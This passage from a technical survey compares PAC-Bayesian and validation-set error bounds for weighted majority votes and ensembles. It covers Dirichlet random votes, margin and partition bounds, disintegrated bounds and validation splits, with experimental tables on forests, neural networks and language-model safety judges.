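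The Dirichlet family makes the average error easy to compute. For a given example, add up the parameters of the voters that err, $\alpha_w$, and of those that are correct, $\alpha_c$. The total weight $W$ of the erring voters then follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_c$, however many voters there are. The random vote errs when $W\ge\frac12$, which has probability

$$\mathbb{P}_{\rho\sim Q}\big(W\ge\tfrac12\big)=I_{1/2}(\alpha_c,\alpha_w).$$

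Here $I_x(a,b)$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, the probability that a beta variable with parameters $a$ and $b$ is at most $x$. When the parameters are whole numbers, this is the probability of fewer than $\alpha_w$ heads in $\alpha_c+\alpha_w-1$ tosses of a fair coin. The formula is smooth in the parameters, so gradient descent can minimise the bound directly.

Suppose the ten chosen voters of the running example are the only voters and are fixed in advance, and the learner chooses equal average weights after seeing the sample. The table gives the probability that a random vote errs on each kind of example.

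| Voters in error | Examples | All parameters 1 | All parameters 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 260 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.020 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.090 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 40 | 0.746 | 0.978 |
| Average | | 0.041 | 0.039 |

Both averages are close to the equally weighted vote's error of 0.04. With a uniform prior, the KL penalty is zero in the first case and 6.96 in the second, so the limits on the random vote's true error are 0.070 and 0.081. Here, the larger penalty from concentrating the weights more tightly outweighs the benefit.

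The penalty grows quickly with the number of voters. In the full running example, suppose the prior sets all 100 parameters to 0.1 and the posterior raises the chosen ten to 10, which gives them 92 percent of the weight on average. The KL penalty is then 41.6, compared with 2.30 for a distribution over single voters. If the random votes erred on 4 percent of the sample, the limit on their true error would be 0.13. Zantedeschi and colleagues acknowledge this growth. They also acknowledge that the penalty does not account for redundancy, so a hundred near-copies of one stump incur the same penalty as a hundred different stumps.

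### Results for random votes

Their experiments used $\delta=0.05$ and averaged ten runs. On two-label data, the voters were decision stumps, which compare one input variable with a threshold. Ten thresholds per variable were fixed in advance. On data with more labels, the voters were random forests trained on crossed halves. The table gives results for the exact Dirichlet formula, in percent.

| Data set | Voters | Test error, tandem | Test error, random votes | Tandem bound | Binomial bound | Random-vote bound |
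|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | stumps | 4.6 | 1.4 | 21.3 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| CodRNA | stumps | 22.9 | 11.8 | 60.6 | 36.2 | 15.2 |
| Adult | stumps | 17.0 | 22.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 24.9 |
| Pendigits | forest | 3.0 | 3.3 | 16.8 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | forest | 14.3 | 14.5 | 44.4 | 30.6 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | forest | 21.1 | 21.3 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 22.4 |

The random-vote bounds are far closer to the test errors, but minimising them does not consistently give more accurate votes. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, minimising the tandem bound instead gave a clearly more accurate vote, though its bound was more than twice as high. Zantedeschi and colleagues suspect that noise is the cause, because their objective depends only on whether $W$ reaches one half, not on how close it comes. On artificial data, their method's advantage in accuracy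 disappeared as they added noise to the inputs.

The table gives forest errors of 14 or 15 percent on MNIST, whereas an ordinary random forest errs on about 3 percent, as in the experiments of Masegosa and colleagues. The table's figures are probably higher because they count an error whenever at least half of the weight is wrong, which with ten labels includes many examples that the vote gets right. The 15.5 percent bound is therefore tight for this stricter count, but it is probably several times the rate at which the forest picks the wrong digit.

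### From random weights to their average

A user who wants one fixed vote will naturally use the average weights. If that vote errs on an example, then $\alpha_w\ge\alpha_c$, and a random vote errs on it with probability at least one half. The fixed vote's error is therefore at most twice the random vote's average error. This bound has a factor of 2 again, but unlike the tandem and binomial bounds, it does not multiply the KL penalty.

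Doubling removes much of the advantage. The bound becomes 9.7 percent on Mushrooms and 30.3 percent on CodRNA, somewhat below the binomial bounds of 11.5 percent and 36.2 percent. On Adult it becomes 49.7 percent, above the binomial bound of 41.1 percent.

### Margins

Doubling allows for the possibility that the fixed vote is wrong wherever the random votes are evenly split. A fixed vote that usually has a clear margin should have a better guarantee, because small changes to its weights rarely change the outcome. Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj developed this idea in *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers* (2022), again using Dirichlet distributions.

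The argument is easiest to follow with two labels, where the margin is $1-2W$. Take a fixed weight vector $\rho$ and draw random weights from the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $K\rho$, whose average is $\rho$. On any example, the probability that the erring weight moves by at least $t$ in a given direction is at most $e^{-2(K+1)t^2}$. Choose a margin $\gamma$ and set $t=\gamma/4$, so that this probability is at most

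$$\eta=e^{-(K+1)\gamma^2/8}.$$

Now compare the two votes through an intermediate threshold. If the fixed vote errs, its margin is at most zero, so a random vote's margin is below $\gamma/2$ except with probability $\eta$. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem limits how often random votes have margins that small on new data. On the sample, a random vote's margin can fall below $\gamma/2$ only if the fixed vote's margin is at most $\gamma$ or the weights moved unusually far. Writing $\hat L_\gamma$ for the fraction of sample examples on which the fixed vote's margin is at most $\gamma$, and $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,\varepsilon)$ for the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le\varepsilon$, we get

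$$L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\le\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\Big(\hat L_\gamma+\eta,\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\Big)+\eta.$$

The learner may choose $\rho$ and $K$ after seeing the sample but must fix $\gamma$ beforehand or divide $\delta$ among a list of values. In the ten-voter example, every correct vote has a margin of at least 0.4. With $\gamma$ just under 0.4 and $K=400$, the KL penalty is 13.0, $\eta$ is about 0.0003 and the bound is 0.093. Doubling the random vote's limit of 0.070 gives 0.139. The margin bound is lower despite its higher KL penalty because it has no factor of 2. If the correct votes had small margins, the bound would require a much larger $K$ or would count many of them as errors.

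The link between margins and new errors goes back to the 1998 paper of Schapire, Freund and colleagues, who wanted to explain why AdaBoost's test error on the letter-recognition data kept falling long after its vote had stopped making training errors. The margins on the training examples were still growing. For a finite set of $M$ possible voters, their theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{P}_D(\text{margin}\le0)\le\mathbb{P}_S(\text{margin}\le\gamma)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\ln n\,\ln M}{\gamma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)}\right).$$

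The number of boosting rounds does not appear in the bound, so a vote of 1,000 trees need not have a worse guarantee than a vote of five. The proof replaces the full vote with a smaller vote whose members are drawn according to the weights, much as the binomial bound does. The newer bound uses Dirichlet draws for the same purpose, and it has explicit constants and can give usable numbers.

Large margins do not fully explain boosting. Breiman's variant, arc-gv, achieved larger minimum margins than AdaBoost but often had higher test error. Later researchers attributed part of the difference to arc-gv's deeper trees and argued that the whole distribution of margins matters, not just the minimum.

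The Dirichlet bound covers boosting that picks from a list of stumps fixed in advance, but not boosting that grows new trees from the same sample. Every stump on the list must keep some weight, or the KL penalty becomes infinite.

### Solving for the fixed vote's error

Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, look more closely at where the factor of 2 comes from. Let $r$ be the average error of a random classifier, and let $L$ be the error of the fixed vote we care about. Split the examples by whether the fixed vote is right or wrong. If the random classifier errs at rate $a$ where the fixed vote is right and at rate $b$ where it is wrong, then

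$$r=bL+a(1-L),\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{r-a}{b-a}.$$

The random classifier can be the Gibbs classifier or a vote with random weights. In the running example, the Gibbs classifier has $r=0.10$. On the 40 examples that the vote gets wrong, six of the ten voters err, so $b=0.6$. On the other 960 examples, 760 of the 9,600 individual votes are wrong, so $a\approx0.079$. The formula gives $L=0.04$, which is exactly the vote's error on the sample.

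To turn this into a bound, we need an upper limit on $r$ and lower limits on $a$ and $b$. We can estimate $a$ and $b$ from data with a version of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, but only for a vote chosen before the sample was drawn. The estimate of $b$ would also use only the examples that the vote gets wrong, 40 in this case.

For a vote chosen from the data, they instead use limits that hold with certainty. The rate $a$ can't be negative, and for the Gibbs classifier $b$ is at least one half, because the vote errs only when voters holding at least half of the weight err. Substituting these worst-case values gives $L\le(r-0)/(\frac12-0)=2r$, the familiar first-order bound.

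The actual weights can rule out the worst case, in which exactly half of the weight is wrong when the vote errs. Suppose three voters have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. No group has a total weight between 0.5 and 0.7, so whenever the vote errs, at least 0.7 of the weight is wrong, and the factor falls from 2 to $1/0.7\approx1.43$. With nine equal weights, the smallest share that can be wrong when the vote errs is 5/9, so the factor is 1.8. With ten equal weights, five voters have exactly half of the weight, so the factor stays at 2.

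Finding the smallest total that reaches one half means splitting the weights into two groups as evenly as possible. This partition problem is hard in the worst case, but a standard solver took 10 to 125 milliseconds in the reported experiments. The same idea works for Dirichlet weights. With nine voters whose parameters are all 1, a random vote errs with probability at least 0.637 wherever the average vote errs, so the factor is 1.57. With parameters of 10, the factor falls to 1.17, but the KL penalty is larger.

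However, large ensembles nearly always allow an almost even split. A hundred voters with irregular weights form $2^{100}$ groups, and unless a few voters dominate, some group will have a total weight just above one half. The method can therefore substantially improve on the factor of 2 only when the weight is concentrated, which is also when voting helps least. After minimising the bound on $r$, Leblanc and Germain adjust the weights to make the most even split more lopsided, for example by setting the smallest weights to zero.

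They compared this *partition bound* with older bounds on 12 data sets, averaging five runs. They used stumps for the seven data sets with two labels and, for the five with more labels, forests of 200 trees trained on crossed halves. For each method, they report the family of distributions with the lowest bound. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Data set | First-order bound | Its test error | Lowest test error among older methods | Partition bound | Its test error |
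|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Svmguide1 | 17.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Haberman | 75.2 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 26.5 |
| Pendigits | 12.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | 26.9 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40.7 | 17.1 | 13.0 | 26.6 | 25.4 |

The partition bound was the lowest on all 12 data sets, often by a factor of about 2, and its test error was within one standard deviation of the best on five. The first three rows suggest that the gain comes from avoiding an unnecessary doubling. There, the partition bound is almost exactly half the first-order bound and the test errors are the same, as we would expect if minimising the first-order bound had already put all the weight on one stump. A vote of one stump has the same error as the stump, so the bound doesn't need to be doubled.

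The MNIST results also fit this explanation. The partition bound of 23.6 percent is for a vote with a test error of 22.6 percent, about five times that of the best forest. With Dirichlet weights, which spread the weight over more trees, the test error was 4.3 percent but the bound was 31.3 percent, twice the roughly 15.5 percent that Zantedeschi and colleagues found for random votes on MNIST. The bound also doubled on Pendigits (from 4.5 to 8.9 percent) and Fashion-MNIST (from 22.4 to 44.8 percent). For real forests, then, the partition step seems to have barely improved on the factor of 2.

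Some of the older bounds were also weaker in these experiments than elsewhere. On the Sensorless dataset, the partition bound was 1.4 percent and the binomial bound was 15.3 percent. In similar forest experiments by Zantedeschi and colleagues, the binomial bound on the same data was 1.3 percent, which would have been at least as tight as the partition bound.

### Certifying one drawn vote

Another way to get a fixed vote is to draw one weight vector from the posterior and use it for every input. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem doesn't cover that vote, because the average error over draws can be low even when a few draws have high error. Bastian and colleagues apply two *disintegrated* PAC-Bayesian bounds, which cover a single draw, to weight vectors.

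In the first, the KL penalty becomes the logarithm of a density ratio at the drawn weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw of $\rho$ from $Q$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho,S)\,\big\|\,L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac{Q(\rho)}{P(\rho)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The proof is shorter than that of the original theorem. Write $f(\rho,S)$ for $n$ times the divergence on the left. Weighting each draw by $P(\rho)/Q(\rho)$ turns an average over $Q$ into an average over $P$:

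$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim Q}\Big[\frac{P(\rho)}{Q(\rho)}e^{f(\rho,S)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim P}\big[e^{f(\rho,S)}\big]\le2\sqrt n.$$

Applying Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw together completes the proof. The average of the log density ratio over draws is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, so a typical drawn vote has about the same penalty as the random vote, though an atypical draw may have a higher or lower one.

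The new guarantee is weaker than the original theorem in that it holds only for the posterior produced by a training procedure fixed in advance, not for all posteriors at once. A team that trains with ten learning rates and keeps the vote with the lowest bound must divide $\delta$ among the ten. The same applies to drawing ten votes and keeping the best.

Their second bound replaces the log density ratio with a Rényi divergence, which compares the whole distributions and so does not depend on the draw:

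$$D_\lambda(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim P}\Big[\Big(\frac{Q(\rho)}{P(\rho)}\Big)^{\lambda}\Big],\qquad\lambda>1.$$

This objective is more stable to minimise, but the numerator of the bound becomes $D_\lambda(Q\|P)+\frac{2\lambda-1}{\lambda-1}\ln\frac2\delta+\ln(2\sqrt n)$. With their choice of $\lambda=1.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the confidence term rises from $\ln20\approx3.0$ to $4\ln40\approx14.8$.

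Bastian and colleagues followed the design of the 2021 experiments. They did ten runs per data set with $\delta=0.05$, using stumps for data sets with two labels and forests on crossed halves for those with more. The table gives average bounds in percent, and the last column gives the test error of the vote trained with the log density ratio.

| Data set | First-order | Tandem | Binomial | Random votes | One draw, log ratio | One draw, Rényi | Test error |
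|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.3 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Haberman | 75.7 | 110.6 | 80.4 | 42.2 | 51.5 | 54.8 | 26.8 |
| Adult | 46.9 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| Splice | 54.7 | 63.7 | 46.4 | 32.1 | 29.3 | 31.7 | 10.1 |
| Pendigits | 21.7 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 47.2 | 44.8 | 30.8 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| Protein | 112.6 | 138.6 | 127.3 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 55.4 |

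Moving from random votes to one drawn vote raises the bound only slightly when there is plenty of data. On MNIST, the bound rises by 0.1 points with the log ratio and 0.7 with the Rényi divergence. On Haberman, with only about 245 training examples, it rises by 9 and 13 points respectively. Splice is the only data set where a drawn vote has the lower bound, but the random-vote results there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.7 points. Training was also faster with the Rényi objective than with the exact random-vote objective, taking 438 seconds instead of 1,795 on Adult.

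All three older bounds are vacuous on Protein because the average tree is wrong more than half the time. The tandem bound is also vacuous on Haberman and TicTacToe. The single-draw bounds stay below 100 percent on every data set, but a limit of 59 percent is of little practical use, and Masegosa and colleagues' equally weighted forest misclassified only 33 percent of the Protein test examples.

The results on the Adult dataset show why these methods should not be judged by their bounds alone. The drawn votes had a test error of 24.07 percent in all ten runs, which is about the share of people in the data who earn more than $50,000, so the votes had evidently learned to predict that nobody does. Their bound was 26.8 percent. Minimising the binomial bound gave a vote with a lower test error, 16.2 percent, but a much higher bound, 41.0 percent.

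### Which classifier each guarantee covers

The rows below compare the guarantees on the ten-voter example. The average weights are equal and $n=1{,}000$ throughout. The single-draw rows assume that the drawn vote has an error of 0.04 on the sample and that the density ratio used in the log ratio is typical.

| Guarantee | Classifier it covers | Dirichlet parameters | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
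| PAC-Bayes-kl over votes | new random weights for every input | 10 each | 0.081 |
| One draw, log density ratio | one drawn vote | 10 each | 0.082 |
| One draw, Rényi divergence | one drawn vote | 10 each | 0.102 |
| Margin, $\gamma$ just under 0.4 | the equally weighted vote | 40 each | 0.093 |
| Twice the random vote's limit | the equally weighted vote | 1 each | 0.139 |
| Binomial, seven voters drawn | the equally weighted vote | none | 0.148 |
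| Tandem | the equally weighted vote | none | 0.220 |
| First-order | the equally weighted vote | none | 0.280 |

A drawn vote is as reproducible as the equally weighted one because its weights stay fixed after the draw. Its guarantee here is only slightly worse than that of the random vote, and much better than the one obtained by doubling. But the drawn weights can differ from those the learner would have preferred, and the guarantee does not cover the preferred weights if the learner switches to them afterwards. With forests trained on crossed halves, the guarantee also covers only the average error of two drawn votes, not the error of either vote alone.

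## Comparison with guarantees from a validation set

In the running example, the bounds on the weighted vote's error range from 0.208 to 0.394, although the vote errs on only 4 percent of the sample. A validation set can give a much tighter bound. Suppose the learner chooses the weights using 750 of the 1,000 examples, then counts the vote's mistakes on the other 250. If there are 10 mistakes, again 4 percent, the vote's true error is at most 0.078 with 95 percent confidence.

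### The bound for one finished vote

Because the learner finished the vote before looking at the validation set, the number of mistakes $k$ on its $m$ examples follows a binomial distribution. Write $p$ for the vote's true error. For any rate $q$ below $p$ and any $s>0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}(k\le qm)=\mathbb{P}\big(e^{-sk}\ge e^{-sqm}\big)\le e^{sqm}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-sk}\big]=\Big(e^{sq}\big(1-p+pe^{-s}\big)\Big)^m.$$

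The right side is smallest when $e^{-s}=\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}$, and substituting this value turns it into $e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)}$. We then set this probability equal to $\delta$. With $V$ for the validation set, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error is no higher than the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho,V)\,\big\|\,p\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{m}.$$

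This is the Chernoff form of the validation-set bound. It has no KL penalty, because the validation examples were not used to choose the weights. It has no factor of 2 either, because we count the vote's own mistakes instead of its members'. With $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is 3.00, compared with 9.45 in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound on the Gibbs error.

Markov's inequality loses a little, and a computer can avoid that loss by working with the binomial probabilities themselves. The exact form of the bound is

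$$\max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom mi p^i(1-p)^{m-i}\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

If the true error were above this value, the vote would make $k$ mistakes or fewer with probability below $\delta$. For 10 mistakes on 250 examples, the exact form gives 0.067 instead of 0.078. The two forms agree when the vote makes no mistakes.

Even a very small validation set gives bounds comparable to the earlier ones here. With one mistake on 25 examples, the Chernoff form gives 0.209 and the exact form 0.176, while the lowest of the earlier bounds was 0.208 using all 1,000 examples. However, chance has a larger effect with so few examples, and a second mistake would raise the Chernoff bound to 0.274.

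### The same theorem with the data divided differently

Lorenzen and colleagues obtain a validation-set bound from the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem itself. They treat the finished vote as the only classifier in the family, so the prior and the posterior both put all their weight on it. The KL penalty is then zero, and the Gibbs error is simply the vote's error:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho,V)\,\big\|\,L(\mathrm{MV}_\rho)\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

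In the running example this gives 0.101, compared with 0.078 from the direct derivation. The difference comes from the technical term $\ln(2\sqrt m)$, which only the PAC-Bayesian proof requires.

Using a validation set is therefore the extreme case of learning a prior from part of the data. The learner uses one part to make every choice and the other only to compute the guarantee, whereas with a prior fixed in advance, it can use all the examples for both.

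This extreme case has occurred in practice with neural networks. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best PAC-Bayesian bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. It adds that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayesian approach becomes equivalent to such a split, with extra complexity and no better performance.

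### Comparing several votes on one validation set

The Chernoff bound covers one vote. If the learner compares $K$ finished votes on the validation set and keeps the best, each vote gets a failure probability of $\delta/K$, and the right side becomes $\ln(K/\delta)/m$. Seldin points out that this kind of validation is ordinary learning with a much smaller set of candidates, so the union bound applies as it did to single voters. The table is for a chosen vote that again makes 10 mistakes on 250 examples.

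| Votes compared, $K$ | Numerator | Limit on the chosen vote's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 5.99 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 9.90 | 0.120 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.81 | 0.154 |

Even with a million candidates, the limit stays well below 0.208. However, the learner must fix the list of candidates before looking at the validation set. If the learner keeps adding new weightings after seeing the scores, there is no valid value of $K$ to put in the formula.

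The learner can also split the validation set, choosing a vote on 125 examples and certifying it on the other 125. The right side then becomes $2\ln(1/\delta)/m$, which equals $\ln(K/\delta)/m$ exactly when $K=1/\delta$, or 20 candidates at 95 percent confidence. With more than 20 candidates, splitting gives the smaller error bound, provided that 125 examples are enough to pick an equally good vote.

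### Fourteen data sets with random forests

Lorenzen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches, on 14 data sets with two labels. They always reserved half of each data set to measure the finished forest's test error, and used the other half in three settings:

- The forest trained on all of the remaining half, and they computed the bounds from out-of-bag examples.
- They divided that half again, trained the forest on one quarter of the data and kept the other quarter as a validation set.
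- They trained as in the first setting, then chose the trees' weights by minimising a bound.

They let the trees grow until every leaf contained a single label, and set $\delta$ to 0.05. The next table shows seven of the data sets in the first two settings.

| Data set | Examples | Test error, no validation set | Out-of-bag first-order bound | Test error, with validation set | Validation-set bound |
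|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 0.152 | 0.428 | 0.154 | 0.169 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 958 | 0.088 | 0.627 | 0.142 | 0.221 |
| Credit-A | 653 | 0.144 | 0.603 | 0.135 | 0.294 |
| WDBC | 569 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.063 | 0.102 |
| Heart | 297 | 0.228 | 0.960 | 0.282 | 0.412 |
| Sonar | 208 | 0.221 | above 1 | 0.250 | 0.510 |

The validation-set bound was the lowest on all 14 data sets. It was below 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip, on 12 of them, compared with six for the out-of-bag bound. Lorenzen and colleagues used the version with the $\ln(2\sqrt m)$ term, so the Chernoff and exact forms would have been lower.

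Nearly all of the gap comes from bounding the average tree's error and doubling the result, rather than from the extra evaluation data. In the second setting, Lorenzen and colleagues also recomputed the first-order bound with the validation examples added to each tree's out-of-bag examples. On Adult it came to 0.426, practically the same as before. Counting the forest's own mistakes on the same validation examples gave 0.169.

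On two data sets, they also varied the strength of the trees. When each split could use only one randomly chosen variable, the trees were weak and often disagreed, and the C-bound with joint limits fell below the first-order bound, as the theory predicts. The validation-set bound was still lower than both.

Obtaining these guarantees usually made the forest less accurate, because it was trained on half as many examples. Its error rose on 11 data sets, stayed the same on two and fell on Credit-A. The increase was only 0.2 percentage points on Adult, but on Tic-Tac-Toe the error rose from 8.8 to 14.2 percent. The choice on Tic-Tac-Toe was therefore between a better forest with a nearly useless guarantee of 0.627 and a worse forest with a guarantee of 0.221.

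The experiment held out half of the available examples for validation. A smaller validation set might have kept the guarantee and recovered some of the accuracy. If 100 held-out Tic-Tac-Toe examples produced 12 mistakes, the Chernoff form would give a bound of 0.214, and about 380 examples would remain for training instead of about 240. The 12 percent error rate is a guess between the two measured rates.

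In the third setting, which covered the seven largest data sets, minimising the first-order bound raised the test error on four, left it the same on two and lowered it only on Tic-Tac-Toe, from 7.9 to 6.9 percent. The bounds fell even where the test error rose. Minimising a C-bound gave almost equal weights and left the errors almost unchanged. Lorenzen and colleagues, writing before the tandem bound appeared, concluded that existing bounds were not strong enough to guide the weighting of good trees.

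### Thirty examples

The argument for doing without a validation set should be strongest when labels are very scarce. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues examined this setting in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, with a theorem about how low a PAC-Bayesian bound can go and an experiment on samples of about 30 examples.

The theorem concerns the general PAC-Bayesian proof, in which a convex function $\Delta(q,p)$ takes the place of the binary kl. For an empirical Gibbs error $\hat g$ and a true one $g$, the proof gives

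$$\Delta(\hat g,g)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln I_\Delta}{n},$$

where $I_\Delta$ is the largest possible mean of $e^{n\Delta}$ for a single fixed classifier. A steeper $\Delta$ would rule out more values of $g$, but it also makes $I_\Delta$ larger. Foong and colleagues show that the two effects can at best cancel, since every convex $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta(q,p)\le\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)+\frac{\ln I_\Delta}{n}.$$

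Any $g$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat g\|g)\le(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta)/n$ therefore passes the test for every $\Delta$, and no bound of this type can exclude it. At best, such a bound matches the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term. In the running example, this lower limit is 0.134 for the Gibbs error, the value Catoni's bound reached with a lucky choice of $C$. The first-order bound on the vote cannot fall below 0.267, whatever the choice of $\Delta$. Nobody has proved that a valid bound can always reach the lower limit.

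When the posterior equals the prior, the lowest bound the standard PAC-Bayesian proof can give is the Chernoff validation-set bound. The exact binomial bound is lower whenever there is at least one mistake, so the standard proof cannot match the best validation-set bound in that case. The gap matters for small samples. With one mistake on 18 examples and $\delta=0.1$, the Chernoff bound is 0.244 and the exact binomial bound is 0.200.

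Foong and colleagues generated 80,000 small classification problems, each with two labels and a single number as input. They trained neural networks to turn a sample into a classifier, using the average value of the bound as the training objective. Training could adapt the family of classifiers, the prior and the learning rule to this type of problem, and in one version also the function $\Delta$. They trained separate networks for the PAC-Bayesian and validation-set bounds and tested all of them on 1,024 new problems.

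The best PAC-Bayesian bounds used 40 percent of the examples to shape the prior, and were slightly lower than any Chernoff validation-set bound. The exact validation-set bound was lower still, and was lowest with 40 percent of the examples (12 of 30) used for training and the rest for validation. But the resulting classifiers had roughly twice the true error of their PAC-Bayesian counterparts, because they had learned from only 12 examples. As with the forests, the validation set gave a better guarantee, but the classifier was worse.

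This experiment favoured the PAC-Bayesian bounds in two ways. The prior was tuned on tens of thousands of similar problems, which few users have, and the bounds would be looser without that tuning. The guarantees were also for randomised classifiers, so they needed no factor of 2. Foong and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Langford, on data sets of about 145 examples, in which validation-set bounds also did better.

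### Neural networks and language-model judges

A PAC-Bayesian bound for a deep ensemble still needs held-out examples, because the networks all train on the same data. Hauptvogel and Igel used half of the CIFAR-10 test set, 5,000 images, to compute their bounds. The same images could instead be used to compute a validation-set bound. An equally weighted ensemble with an error of 6.2 percent would misclassify about 310 of them. The table compares the resulting validation-set bound, with $\delta=0.05$, to the reported tandem bounds for ResNet20 ensembles.

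| Guarantee from 5,000 held-out images | Limit on the vote's error |
|---|---|
| Tandem bound, equal weights, final networks only | 0.282 |
| Tandem bound, optimised weights, with checkpoints | 0.257 |
| Validation-set bound, Chernoff form (calculated) | 0.071 |
| Validation-set bound, exact form (calculated) | 0.068 |

The calculated limits apply only if nobody used the 5,000 images to choose the weights. A learner who wants optimised weights could choose them on 2,500 images and certify the vote on the other 2,500. With the same error rate, the Chernoff limit would be 0.075, still less than a third of the tandem bound. For deep ensembles, the tandem bound is therefore useful for choosing weights, but there is little reason to report it as the guarantee.

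PAC-Bayesian bounds compare better when they apply to a single classifier with a very short description. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They adjust an existing safety model by training a few parameters, which they then round and compress. Their prior favours short descriptions, and their posterior puts all its weight on the finished judge, so the guarantee has no factor of 2 and covers the judge that people would deploy. They tested five safety models on four benchmarks and obtained usable and often tight bounds, using the same data for training and certification.

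In one of their examples, the adjustment to a model with eight billion parameters takes 80 bits. Their formula adds 11 bits to mark where the description ends, which makes the KL penalty $91\ln2\approx63$. At the same error rate, a validation set of $m$ examples gives the same limit as a PAC-Bayesian bound from $n$ examples when

$$\frac mn=\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}.$$

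With 10,000 labelled examples and a penalty of 63, roughly 420 held-out examples would give as strong a guarantee as the PAC-Bayesian bound gives with all 10,000. Avoiding a validation set therefore saves about 4 percent of the labels in this calculation. The saving is modest, but it may be worthwhile when experts must label every example.

Another reason Lamb and colleagues prefer their bound is that a validation-set bound depends only on the held-out error and the number of examples, so it does not explain why one judge generalises better than another. In their results, the tightness of the certificate depended more on the complexity of the adjustment than on the size of the underlying model. This follows partly from the form of the bound, which directly includes the length of the description but not the size of the frozen model.

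### Accurate estimates that are not guarantees

Many practitioners use neither kind of bound and rely instead on a forest's out-of-bag error or on cross-validation. These estimates are usually good because each prediction comes from classifiers that did not train on that example. The average error over all examples is therefore close to the error of a model trained on slightly less data.

A guarantee also needs a limit on how far the estimate can be from the true error, and this limit is harder to prove for cross-validation than for a validation set. A finished vote's mistakes on a validation set are independent across examples, so their number follows a binomial distribution. In cross-validation, every example helps to train the models that classify the other examples, so the mistakes can depend on each other and the binomial distribution no longer applies.

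An example that Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Hold-Out*, take from Kearns and Ron shows how badly this can go. Half of all examples are positive, at random, and a foolish learning rule predicts "positive" for every input if it has seen an even number of positive examples, and "negative" otherwise. Its true error is always 50 percent. Now estimate the error by leaving out one example at a time:

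- If the full sample has an even number of positives, leaving out a positive example makes the count odd, so the rule predicts "negative" and errs. Leaving out a negative example keeps the count even, and the rule errs again. The estimate is 100 percent.
- If the number of positives is odd, the same reasoning makes every prediction correct, and the estimate is zero.

The estimate is correct on average, but each individual estimate is off by 50 percentage points, however large the sample. Sensible learning methods do not behave like this, because adding or removing one example barely changes their predictions. But a proof has to assume this kind of stability, which is difficult to verify for a forest or a neural network.

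Blum and colleagues avoid the stability assumption by giving a guarantee for a different classifier. In $k$-fold cross-validation, the learner divides the data into $k$ parts and trains $k$ classifiers, each on all parts but one. Blum and colleagues keep these $k$ classifiers and pick one at random for each new input, whereas most people train a final model on all the data. The true error of this randomised classifier is the average of the $k$ true errors, and the cross-validation estimate is the average of the $k$ measured errors. The difference between the two is therefore the average of $k$ differences, one per classifier, and by Jensen's inequality its typical size is no larger than that of a single one. Cross-validation is thus at least as reliable as a validation set of $n/k$ examples, and under mild conditions strictly more reliable for $k$ between 3 and $n-1$.

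The bound they prove gives no credit for the improvement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of the randomised classifier exceeds the estimate by at most

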